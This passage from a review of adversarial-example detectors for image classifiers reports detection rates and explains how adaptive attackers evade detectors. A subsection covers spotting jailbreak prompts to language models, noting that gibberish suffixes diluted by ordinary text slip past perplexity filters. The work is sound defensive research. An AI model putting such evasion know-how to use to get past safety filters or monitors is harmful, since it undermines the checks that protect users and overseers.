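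Results on MNIST did not predict results on the other datasets well. Feature squeezing caught 95% of attacks on MNIST but less than half on each of the others. NIC had the highest average detection rate on every dataset. However, its perfect score against all 17 attacks on Tiny ImageNet is surprising and needs an independent check, since it missed a fifth of attacks on the simpler CIFAR-10 images. NIC was also the slowest detector, and Aldahdooh and colleagues left it out of the tests with a substitute network because it took too much computation.

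NIC did less well against black-box attacks, catching an average of 58% of them on CIFAR-10, compared with 93% for SFAD and 89% for LID. Its false positive rate of 10% is also too high for most uses, because false alarms would far outnumber correctly detected attacks wherever attacks are rare.

Types of detector also differ in a way the averages don't show. The next table shows results for feature squeezing and LID against projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10, ordered from weak to strong, with false positive rates in brackets.

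| Attack | Feature squeezing | LID |
|---|---|---|
| L2, budget 0.25 | 74% (5%) | 31% (17%) |
| L2, budget 0.5 | 45% (5%) | 78% (18%) |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 8% (5%) | 94% (2%) |
| L∞, budget 16/255 | 0.2% (5%) | 99% (0.3%) |

A weak attack leaves the image near the decision boundary, where squeezing easily changes its label. A strong attack can push the image so far into the wrong class that squeezing doesn't change the label, but the activations then tend to be more unusual. Combining squeezing with a test of the activations might therefore detect more attacks than either alone, although each extra test adds false alarms.

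### Two ways of finding the nearest class

Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, look for disagreement between two measures applied to the same activations. KoALA stores a prototype for each class, which for an ordinary image classifier is the average activation list of its training images. It scales the lists so that their entries are positive and add up to 1. For an input with activations p, it finds the nearest prototype c in two ways:

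- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ/pᵢ), is sensitive to small changes spread over many activations.
- An L0-style distance counts the activations for which |cᵢ − pᵢ| is more than τ times the average difference. It is meant to catch large changes to a few activations.

If both measures choose the same class, KoALA returns that class. If not, it flags the input and gives no label. For example, suppose p is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and τ is 0.75.

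| Prototype | KL divergence | L0-style distance |
|---|---|---|
| A: (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.02 | 4 |
| B: (0.45, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.18 | 2 |

A is nearer by KL divergence because all its differences are small, but B is nearer by the L0-style distance because it differs in only two places. KoALA flags the input because the two measures give different answers. The L0-style distance depends on how the differences are distributed, not on their overall size, so doubling every difference would leave it unchanged.

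Li and Shoukry prove that an attack cannot make both measures select the wrong class if four conditions hold. The attack moves the activations by a limited distance, and it changes none of them by more than 3/16 of its original value. Both measures select the correct class on the clean input, and the prototypes of the correct and wrong classes differ by enough in at least one activation. In their proof outline, Li and Shoukry find a suitable τ for a given attack, whereas the working detector uses a τ fixed in advance.

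An operator cannot check these conditions for an incoming image, because they depend on its true class and its activations before the attack. With a budget of 2/255, 3,345 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images met the conditions. KoALA made no errors on these images but caught only 42% of attacks on the rest. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, only 510 of 5,000 Tiny ImageNet images met the conditions.

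Across all CIFAR-10 images, KoALA caught 81% of these attacks with a precision of 0.94, which implies that it flagged about 5% of clean images. With CLIP, it caught 85% with a precision of 0.66. Since half the test images were attacks, this implies that it flagged about 44% of clean images.

An extended version, KoALA+, adds a short code for each class to the activations, which moves the prototypes further apart. Li and Shoukry report that it caught 97% of projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10, with a precision of 0.96. In a separate comparison with the same attack type and budget, they report 71%. The second figure leaves out images that KoALA+ had already flagged before the attack, but these were too few to explain the gap.

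That comparison also included older detectors:

| Detector | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign method | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoALA+ | 71% | 74% | 69% |
| Feature squeezing | 100% | 5% | 14% |
| MagNet | 0% | 55% | 72% |

KoALA+ was the most consistent detector. Feature squeezing scored 14% here, but it caught nearly all Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 in Xu and colleagues' own tests, so the low score may reflect a different configuration.

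The attacks that Li and Shoukry list are standard methods of producing a wrong label. An attacker who knew about KoALA would look for an input on which both measures choose the same wrong class, and resistance to the standard methods is weak evidence that such an input is hard to find.

Disagreement can also be a sign that the classifier has stopped working. When Li and Shoukry added a third measure to the CLIP version, detection rose to 94%. They attribute this to attacks that made the predictions from all three measures nearly random, since three random predictions among 200 classes rarely match. A detector like this might stop an attack, but it wouldn't help recover the correct label.

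### Testing a batch instead of one input

A sign too faint to classify a single input may be clear across a group. A two-sample test compares a batch of incoming inputs with a reference set of clean ones to assess whether both could come from the same distribution. Researchers have mostly used the MMD, the distance between sets of samples that Bao and colleagues applied to small and large models.

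The detector sets its threshold with a permutation test. It pools the two sets, repeatedly splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance between the groups each time. It flags the batch if the real distance exceeds 95% of the random ones. This way, it flags at most 5% of clean batches, whatever the data's distribution.

The test can miss adversarial inputs if the batch is too small. Suppose three clean inputs have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and three incoming ones have scores of 7, 8 and 9. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two labelled groups of three, and two of them (the real division and the same division with the groups swapped) separate the averages this widely. A gap this large would therefore occur by chance 10% of the time, which is too often to flag the batch at the 5% level. With four scores in each group, separated just as cleanly,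 the chance is 2 in 70, or 2.9%, which is low enough to flag it.

Xu and colleagues considered an early MMD test impractical because it needed many inputs and could not identify individual attacks. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such tests as a monitor instead. The operator keeps a queue of recent inputs, tests them together and sends any suspicious batch to another defence or a human reviewer. *USAD* aims to make this work with small batches.

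### Spread and stability in USAD

Zhou and colleagues argue that the MMD is poorly suited to this task because it responds mainly to shifts in the average. Attacks may instead change how widely the activations are spread or how stable they are. USAD measures each of these in the classifier's last hidden layer.

It measures spread with a kernel that gives two identical inputs a similarity of 1. The spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between different inputs in the set. If the average similarity is 0.6 for clean inputs and 0.3 for incoming ones, their spreads are 0.4 and 0.7. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference, 0.3² = 0.09.

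To measure stability, USAD adds random noise to each input several times and computes one covariance matrix per input from the resulting activations. It then compares the matrices from the two sets using an MMD, which Zhou and colleagues call the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy. Like feature squeezing, this assumes that inputs near a decision boundary react more strongly to a harmless change.

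USAD combines the two discrepancies, accounting for how much each varies on clean data and how much they overlap, and runs a permutation test on the result. It flagged every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images when all ten had been attacked by projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255. The best competing test, which combines several versions of the MMD, flagged 75% of the batches, and a test that uses a single version flagged 29%. The attacks in this comparison were not designed to evade the detector.

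Mixing in clean images makes detection much harder. The table shows how often each test flagged a batch of 50.

| Share of clean images | USAD | Variance discrepancy alone | Single MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 60% | 90% | 99.8% | 20% |
| 80% | 35% | 78% | 5% |
| 100% (false alarms) | 4% | 6% | 4% |

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, about 5% of batches of 50 contain an attack, and that attack makes up only 2% of the batch. A test with a 5% false positive rate would therefore be almost useless on mixed traffic. Grouping inputs by account would help against someone who probes a model repeatedly. Harmless changes in the inputs, such as a new camera or a switch from daytime to night-time photographs, can also trigger USAD if they alter the spread or stability of the activations.

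Zhou and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which try to fool the classifier while lowering the discrepancy the detector measures. In each row of the next table, the adaptive attack targets the test named in that row.

| Test | Ordinary attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 49% | 39% | 91% |
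| USAD | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The variance discrepancy is the better test on its own if the attacker ignores it, but it loses most of its power once the attacker accounts for it. The covariance discrepancy is weaker at first but harder to suppress. An attacker who faces USAD has to lower both while still producing a wrong label. This makes the attack harder to optimise, so the 82% may partly reflect how well Zhou and colleagues' search worked, and a better search could only lower it.

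## Which internal signals should a detector read?

A network computes thousands of hidden activations for each input, and the designer of a detector has to decide which of them to use. USAD reads only the last hidden layer, while other detectors combine several layers. Choosing activations is a feature selection problem, in which a feature is a number the detector receives, such as one unit's activation or a summary of a whole layer. A detector that uses too few features may miss an attack, but using many takes more computation and, if the detector is trained on examples of attacks, can lead it to learn peculiarities of those examples.

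### Disagreement between layers

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) look for the layers where the effect of an attack suddenly grows. They ran a clean image and an altered version through the same network, measured the average squared change per unit at every layer, and divided each layer's change by the previous layer's. For example, if the changes at five successive layers are 0.01, 0.01, 0.012, 0.24 and 0.25, the growth factors are 1, 1.2, 20 and 1.04, and the jump of 20 makes up 86% of their sum.

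In tests on 12 combinations of dataset and network, attacks pushed at least one growth factor above its normal limit in 87.5% of cases, whereas cropping, flipping or adding random noise did so in 3.6%. Under attack, the largest factor made up 70% of the sum on average.

A working detector has no clean version to compare with, so Yun and colleagues use two substitutes. For the first, they train small networks on clean images to reconstruct each earlier layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. If an attack changes the layers inconsistently, the reconstructions should be poor. With n reconstructed layers, the score is:

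reconstruction score = (ln n − H) × ln(average error)

H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax converts them into shares. It is largest when all the errors are equal, so the first bracket measures how far the errors are concentrated in a few layers. For example, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, which have the same average, give 0.78.

The second substitute applies a few learned transformations to the image and divides the change in the prediction by the change in the hidden activations. It gives more weight to images whose original prediction was uncertain. This resembles feature squeezing, but it accounts for how much each transformation changes the hidden activations.

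To combine the two scores, the detector ranks each one among scores for clean images and converts the rank to a position on a normal curve. For example, a score higher than 97.7% of clean scores becomes 2. The detector then squares both results and adds them, so an unusually low score also counts as suspicious.

Yun and colleagues removed one term at a time to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over five attacks on CIFAR-10, none of which was designed to evade the detector.

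| Score | Term removed | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | none | 0.964 |
| Reconstruction | concentration in a few layers | 0.954 |
| Reconstruction | average size of the errors | 0.864 |
| Prediction change | none | 0.981 |
| Prediction change | change in the prediction | 0.939 |
| Prediction change | change in the hidden activations | 0.813 |
| Prediction change | uncertainty of the original prediction | 0.802 |

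The concentration term, which comes directly from the idea of a few large shifts, adds only 0.01 to the ROC-AUC. The average size of the errors contributes much more. The detector may therefore work mainly because attacked images are harder to reconstruct overall.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the combined detector caught 99.3% of projected gradient descent attacks, 84.8% of fast gradient sign method attacks, and 88.9% of images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. When the threshold flagged half of all clean images, the detector still caught only 93.9% of the AutoAttack images. These two AutoAttack rates limit the ROC-AUC to about 0.96, so the value of almost 1 that Yun and colleagues report for AutoAttack elsewhere must come from a different setting.

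The detector is small compared with BEYOND, an earlier detector that relies on a large external network. It adds about 1.5 times as many parameters as the classifier it protects, while BEYOND adds 12 times as many. But if its threshold is set on one kind of clean image, it can flag too many clean images of another kind. In five tests with shifted data, Yun and colleagues had to recalibrate on clean images of the new kind to bring the false positive rate back to about 5%.

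### Neurons chosen by explanation

An attribution method scores how much each input or neuron contributed to an output. In a linear classifier, an input's contribution is its weight times its value. A designer can use these scores to pick neurons by their influence or meaning instead of by layer.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability*, a 2018 paper on face recognition, proposed a detector called AmI. It identifies "witness" neurons, those associated with features that people recognise, such as eyes, noses and mouths. AmI then makes a second version of the network in which these neurons are stronger and the others weaker, and flags an image if the two versions identify the face as different people. The assumption is that a correct identification depends on features people understand, and that an attack works through other neurons.

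Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tested AmI again and found that its results depend heavily on one constant, β. AmI multiplies a witness neuron's activation v by:

1.15 + 1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the witness activations. For a neuron two standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is 1.18 at the default β of 60 and 1.48 at a β of 5.

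With its default setting, AmI caught between 19% and 66% of attacks, depending on the type, although the original paper reported 85% to 98%. Ma and Ye reproduced the original figures exactly, but only by choosing β separately for different attacks, with values from 8 to 19. An operator could not do this without knowing the attack in advance.

Lowering β also produces false alarms. Ma and Ye ran AmI with β = 5 on 6,705 images produced by the Carlini–Wagner attack. It flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the original network. They count the other 5,385 as benign because the network still identified those faces correctly, but AmI flagged 4,948 of them (92%). Ma and Ye criticise the original evaluation for using only adversarial test images, which could not reveal this problem. Witness neurons may still carry a useful signal despite the false alarms.

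They also got different results with different operating systems and deep-learning software. Each of those comparisons used only a handful of images, and the pre-trained networks differed between software packages, so the cause is uncertain.

### The path of a computation

*NeuroTrace* selects neurons separately for each input and represents the network's run on that input as a graph. Each node is a neuron in a fully connected layer or a channel in a convolutional layer, and is described by the mean, L2 norm and sparsity of its activation. The method keeps only nodes whose activations exceed a threshold, and labels the links between them with the network's learned weights.

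A graph neural network then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial. In each of its three layers, every node combines its own numbers with an average of its neighbours' numbers. At the end, the network averages all the nodes and computes a score.

The learned weights are the same for every input, so two graphs from the same network can differ only in their activations and in which nodes pass the threshold. The links show how the measurements relate to each other, but add no new measurement of the input. Training a detector on the same node values without the links would test whether they help. *NeuroTrace* leaves detailed ablations to future work, so its results cannot show how much the links contribute.

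On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy and ROC-AUC exceeded 96% for each of six attacks when it was trained on the same attack. But the perturbation budget was up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and such large changes should be much easier to detect. Each test also used only 200 clean images, so a 1% false positive rate is two images, far too few to measure performance at that rate reliably.

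Building a graph took 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on a data-centre graphics processor, and each graph took up 0.5 to 2 megabytes. Storing the graphs for a million images would require 0.5 to 2 terabytes.

### Moving a detector to another network

A detector that reads activations depends on the network that produces them. If the operator replaces the classifier, unit 12 of the new network has no particular relation to unit 12 of the old one. *GraphRectify* tries to keep part of the old detector and adapt the rest.

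The detector reads four stages of the classifier, from early to late. At each stage, it averages every channel over the image and converts the result into a node of 128 numbers. It links nodes that point in similar directions, passes information between them twice, and computes a score from the nodes and the strengths of their links.

When the classifier changes, the part that processes the graph stays fixed. Training adjusts only the conversion from activations to nodes and a small correction network for each stage. If v_new is a node from the new classifier and v_old is the matching node from the old one, the corrected node is:

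v_new + 0.1 × tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

R is the correction network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each of the 128 numbers by at most 0.1. The old classifier must still process every image after the operator has replaced it, which is the method's main extra computation.

The tests covered three datasets and three pairs of classifiers, with attacks that tried to fool both the classifier and the detector. The transferred detector had an average ROC-AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for one trained from scratch on the new classifier. Its advantage depended on how much data was available for training on the new classifier.

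| Share of the data used | Transferred | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.764 | 0.789 |
| 5% | 0.878 | 0.850 |
| 10% | 0.903 | 0.856 |
| 25% | 0.918 | 0.854 |
| 100% | 0.918 | 0.850 |

Attaching the old detector to the new classifier without any training gave 0.299, which is worse than guessing. *GraphRectify* attributes this to the mismatch between the two networks' activations. The attacks may also contribute, because they are designed to lower the detector's score. If a detector carries little information, this alone can give adversarial images lower scores than clean ones.

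The gain appeared only when the detector could compare two networks' activations for the same image. A version that kept the old detector's graph processing but did not receive the old classifier's activations scored 0.819, below the detector trained from scratch, so reusing the graph processing may not explain the gain. A new detector trained on both networks' activations might do as well, but the experiments did not test this.

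Short training may also have limited the detector trained from scratch. Each pass used at most 20 batches of 128 images, which helps explain why its results stopped improving as more data became available. But short training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap was larger on SVHN, the house-number photographs (0.819 against 0.938 on average), where the detector had 30 passes, than on CIFAR-10, where it had only five.

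Even the transferred detector would raise too many false alarms for routine use. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it correctly classified only 71% of inputs as clean or adversarial.

### Responses to seventy prompts

Models like CLIP, which match images with text, offer a different set of signals. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use such a model to measure how similar each image is to each of 70 general prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. An attack that changes the predicted class may also change the image's similarity to the other prompts.

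The detector condenses the 70 values into 43 features. Most describe the average, spread and maximum within each category. Others measure how much the responses differ between prompts with similar meanings. For example, if two closely linked prompts have values of 0.30 and 0.10, their squared difference, 0.04, adds to a measure of irregularity. Two features are Mahalanobis distances from the typical responses to clean images. Two more measure stability by comparing the original image with three copies that the detector has slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast. A small neural network uses the 43 features to classify the image.

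Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained versions of the detector with different groups of features. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent, including the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Features | Number | ROC-AUC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 30 | 0.947 | 74.1% |
| Categories and distances from clean responses | 32 | 0.953 | 76.5% |
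| Categories and related prompts | 38 | 0.967 | 84.0% |
| Categories and stability | 32 | 0.978 | 88.3% |
| Categories, related prompts and stability | 40 | 0.986 | 92.2% |
| All | 43 | 0.987 | 92.9% |

The two stability features helped more than the eight describing related prompts. They also take the longest to compute, because the image encoder must process the three extra copies. The full detector took 29 milliseconds per image, and a version without the copies took 13.

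A detector trained only on projected gradient descent attacks kept a ROC-AUC of at least 0.90 against four other attacks. In a separate comparison, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used attacks that took each detector into account. The average ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.793 for response profiles and 0.693 for Mahalanobis distance computed on the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the image inside the model. Response profiles still did better, but both results are too low for an operator who needs few false alarms.

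### Reading the power supply

Some operators cannot read any activations, such as a manufacturer that buys a neural network as a sealed program for a microcontroller. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects attacks on such a device from its power consumption, which varies slightly with the numbers it processes.

Before deployment, the operator runs about 100 clean inputs of each class and records the voltage across a small resistor in the power supply. A filter keeps only frequencies close to 26.25 MHz, where the device's activity shows up consistently. One recording from each class becomes the template, and its correlations with the others in that class show how much clean recordings normally vary.

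The detector correlates each new input's recording with the template for the predicted class. It flags the input if a t-test gives a probability below 0.00001 that a clean input of that class would differ this much. With 100 clean recordings, this threshold is about 4.7 standard deviations from the clean average.

Paul and Zuzak also tested which layer's power use best revealed an attack. Later layers generally gave lower probabilities under attack, and the last fully connected layer gave the lowest, so the detector reads only the part of the recording that covers this layer. But they based this choice on only one attacked input for each of two networks.

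The researchers also tried to show that unusual activations cause the unusual power use. They altered handwritten 0s so that the network labelled them 6, and compared their activations with those of ordinary 0s. The difference was large, but a genuine 6 would also differ greatly from ordinary 0s, because the network must activate the neuron for 6 to give that label. The power measurements are better evidence, because in those the altered digits were compared with the template for genuine 6s.

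Across two microcontrollers, three networks and 318,400 tests, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The published detection rate of 99.984% implies that roughly 250,000 of the tests were attacks and 68,000 were clean inputs. If those clean inputs were independent and typical of normal use, the true false positive rate is probably below 1 in 20,000. At that rate, even if only one input in 1,000 were an attack, at least 95% of alarms would be genuine, a far higher share than for any other detector in this section.

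These conditions may not hold outside the laboratory. Ageing, a hardware fault or a network update can change power use and cause alarms, and the operator must record new templates for each combination of device and network. Speed is also uncertain. Detection on the microcontroller takes about 2.6 milliseconds in total, compared with 1 millisecond for the network alone. But the built-in converters take only about 5 million samples per second, so they can directly represent frequencies only up to about 2.6 MHz. They would record the 26.25 MHz signal as a false lower frequency, so the accuracy of detection with these converters must be tested separately. An external converter takes 105 million samples per second, but sending the recording to another chip raises the total time to between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection.

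### Detecting adversarial prompts

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's brightness can. An attacker who wants a language model to ignore its safety training can add a string of meaningless characters to a request or rewrite the request as a story. A detector can look for improbable text, judge what the text means, or read the model's hidden activations.

A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities pᵢ:

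perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If an attacker adds four meaningless tokens with probabilities of 0.001 each, the perplexity rises to 53. If the same meaningless tokens follow 96 ordinary ones, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 3.6. A filter can avoid this dilution by checking short stretches of text separately. But it still cannot detect an attack in fluent prose, and it may flag harmless computer code or rare names.

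A trained input classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt and estimates whether it is an attack or a harmful request. It can recognise fluent attacks if its training examples include similar ones. The operator has to run it on each prompt, and a 1-billion-parameter classifier adds roughly an eighth to the computation an 8-billion-parameter model uses to read the prompt.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads activations the protected model has already computed. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe computes w·h + b and compares it with a threshold. With 4,096 activations, this takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model itself. However, a probe is trained on one model's activations, so the operator has to retrain it when the model changes, as with image detectors.

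A probe that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one token in 10,000, and errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of harmless texts of 500 tokens. Averaging the score over many tokens reduces the effect of isolated errors, but it can hide a short attack.

Training a linear probe with the LASSO's L1 penalty would leave nonzero weights on only some of the layer's activations. This would save almost no compute, because a linear probe already needs so little. Its main use would be to show which activations carry the signal, although the LASSO is unreliable at selecting among redundant features.

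### How few signals are enough

Many of the signals in a deep network overlap, because a change at one layer affects the layers after it. Yun and colleagues found that it made little difference where their detector started reading a network with 56 blocks of layers. Compared with the best starting points they found for the detector's two scores, starting both at the first block lowered the average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Starting both at block 30 lowered it by 0.008, so ignoring the first half of the network was no worse than reading all of it.

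The detector could also work with much smaller reconstruction networks. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues reduced the networks' hidden layers from 256 units to 4, and the ROC-AUC against projected gradient descent fell only from 0.998 to 0.996. The reduction worked less well for MobileNet, a compact classifier, where going from 64 units to 2 lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.974 to 0.877.

A detector can sometimes rely on a single number. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their 43 features with the model's confidence in its predicted class. On Tiny ImageNet, with one of their three models, confidence alone had a higher ROC-AUC than the 43 features against four of the five attacks, and exceeded 0.99 against all five. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, the same model's confidence scored between 0.63 and 0.88, while the 43 features scored at least 0.97.

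The best signals also depend on the attack. When Yun and colleagues removed the change in hidden activations from their prediction-change score, the ROC-AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 0.971 to 0.993. Against AutoAttack, it fell from 0.996 to 0.500, no better than guessing. A designer who selected signals using only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have discarded the one needed to detect AutoAttack. A small set of signals can be enough for a known attack, but the designer needs to test the set on attacks that weren't used to choose it.

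## Do detectors hold up against an attacker who knows them?

Many of the detection rates reported so far come from attacks that ignore the detector and search only for inputs the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who knows the detector searches for misclassified inputs that the detector also accepts.

Suppose 1,000 altered versions of an image fool the classifier within the perturbation budget, and the detector flags 990 of them. If a standard attack stops at one of the 990, the detector looks perfect, but an attacker who knows the detector needs to find only one of the other ten. A detection rate measured on a standard attack therefore applies only to the kind of inputs that attack tends to produce, which may be a small and unusual part of all adversarial inputs.

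In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one built after the designer has completely specified the defence, by an attacker limited only by the stated threat model. If the designer then changes the defence, it must be tested again with an attack on the new version.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered three levels of knowledge:

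- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the designer trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows all its parameters.

In every attack, the attacker tried to produce a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average L2 size of the change the attacker needed to make to the input, so a useful detector should force a larger change. The table shows the main results for attackers who know the least and the most about the detector.

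| Detector | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | caught 98.5% on MNIST | evaded every time, with a 10% larger change |
| Separate network that reads the image | caught 98% on MNIST | evaded every time, with a 13% larger change |
| Network that reads hidden layers | caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | evaded, with a 34% larger change |
| Principal components of the image | worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | evaded |
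| Classifier limited to the first principal components | not reported | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | had already failed |
| MMD | missed a set of 100 attacks, and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | had already failed |
| Kernel density | worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | evaded on MNIST, with an 86% larger change |
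| Dropout uncertainty | caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | evaded 98% of the time, with a change 80% larger on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | corrected 80% of labels | no larger change needed |

Several detectors failed even against attacks that weren't tailored to them. The network that reads hidden layers had caught 99% of simpler attacks but did much worse when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger one. On CIFAR-10, the first two detectors could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of clean images, although their designers had not claimed they would work on that dataset.

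Attackers with limited knowledge usually succeeded. An attacker who trained a substitute model on different data evaded the extra-class detector 98% of the time, the same rate as against an unprotected network, with a change to the input only 4% larger. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, did as well as one with full knowledge. Against the dropout detector, 90% of the attacks computed on a substitute model succeeded, and making the change 15% larger raised this to 98%.

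Dropout was the most successful of the ten defences, and the only one that Carlini and Wagner say they did not completely break. An attacker could still evade it on CIFAR-10 with changes to the images that were too small to see.

### Signs of an attack that proved to be artefacts

Some of the detectors relied on a difference between clean and adversarial images that was specific to the dataset. On MNIST, adversarial digits make more use of the last principal components than clean digits do, because pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components are concentrated on those pixels and account for almost none of the variation in clean images, so even a faint change at the border stands out. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on them.

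Low density is not a general sign of an adversarial input either. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image lay in a denser region than its original 80% of the time, so a density detector would tend to give the original the more anomalous score.

Carlini and Wagner argued from the MMD results that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect attacks. Zhou and colleagues' USAD is such a modification, and it works on small batches that contain only attacks.

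The detector that limits the classifier to the first principal components resembles feature selection. Keeping 25 of 784 components made a small fully connected network nearly three times as hard to fool. But an unprotected convolutional network was more accurate than this limited network and even harder to fool. Limiting the convolutional network's input in the same way did not help, so the discarded components were not the main source of its vulnerability.

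### Feature squeezing against stronger attacks

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested feature squeezing against an attacker with full knowledge. They sampled 100 test images from each dataset, kept those that the classifier labelled correctly, and found a successful attack on every one. The table shows the average L2 size of the change needed to fool a classifier that sees only the squeezed image.

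| Dataset | No squeezing | Fewer colour levels | Median smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 |

Reducing the colour levels forced the attacker to make a larger change to the image, but median smoothing gave no protection. The full detector was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. An attacker had to change an input only slightly more to evade all three than to evade the strongest one. Squeezing and a test of hidden activations catch different standard attacks, but this result makes it doubtful that combining them would stop an informed attacker.

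Feature squeezing can fail even against an attack that isn't designed to evade it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, modified existing attacks to target higher confidence in the wrong label. At the setting Xu and colleagues used, the Carlini–Wagner attack never got past the MNIST detector. At a stronger setting, it succeeded on 87% of images, while the average L2 change rose from 1.96 to 3.59. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 32% to 96%, and the average L2 change rose from 0.27 to 1.42.

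Xu and colleagues object that He and colleagues let the attacker change any pixel by any amount, which makes the success rates weak evidence about robustness. They tested the same kind of attack with a limit on the change, and its success rate rose as they raised the limit. The objection is partly justified for MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice changes of about 3.8. It is less justified for CIFAR-10, where an L2 change of 0.945 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values is about 4/255 per value, half the usual L∞ budget.

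Xu and colleagues also suggest choosing the squeezing operation at random, so that an attacker cannot prepare for it. The dropout results suggest that randomness can make an attack harder, but not that it stops one.

Attribution-based detectors have a weaker record. AmI did badly in Ma and Ye's tests even without an attacker who knew about the detector, and an adaptive attack could only lower its detection rates.

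### Adaptive tests that are too weak

Designers responded to these failures by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including some detectors, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their attacks substantially reduced the claimed robustness of all thirteen, including those whose designers had tried adaptive attacks.

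One detector adds random noise to an image many times and checks whether the class scores shift. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks either stop just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label, or go so far into the wrong class that the network's confidence is abnormally high. They then found adversarial inputs with ordinary stability and confidence, and the detector caught none of them, though it still flagged some clean images.

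An earlier version of the attack cut detection rates to 17% when the detector used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten. The detector with ten types did worse because the test for each type had to be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate fixed.

An adaptive test can easily mislead, since a failed attack may mean that no adversarial input exists or only that the search was poor. In Carlini and Wagner's work on dropout, the detector still caught 60% of the inputs from their first adaptive attack, but their second attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, they would have reported a fairly robust detector.

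### What a credible test requires

The attack must target both the classifier and the detector. When a new detector is compared with rivals, each rival must also be tested with an attack aimed at its own score. Otherwise the new detector faces an informed attacker while the old ones do not, or the reverse.

Testing a detector with one attack is not enough, and averaging the success rates of several attacks can understate how often it fails. Suppose attack A defeats a detector on five images out of ten, and attack B defeats it on the other five. The average success rate is 50%, but the detector has failed on all ten images. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

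The tester also has to check that the gradients used in the attack are reliable. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which is feature selection repeated for every input. A tiny change to the image can abruptly alter which activations survive, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a slightly larger change. Attacks that follow the gradient fail, and the network looks robust. When they averaged out these abrupt changes, accuracy under attack fell to 0%, and to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training.

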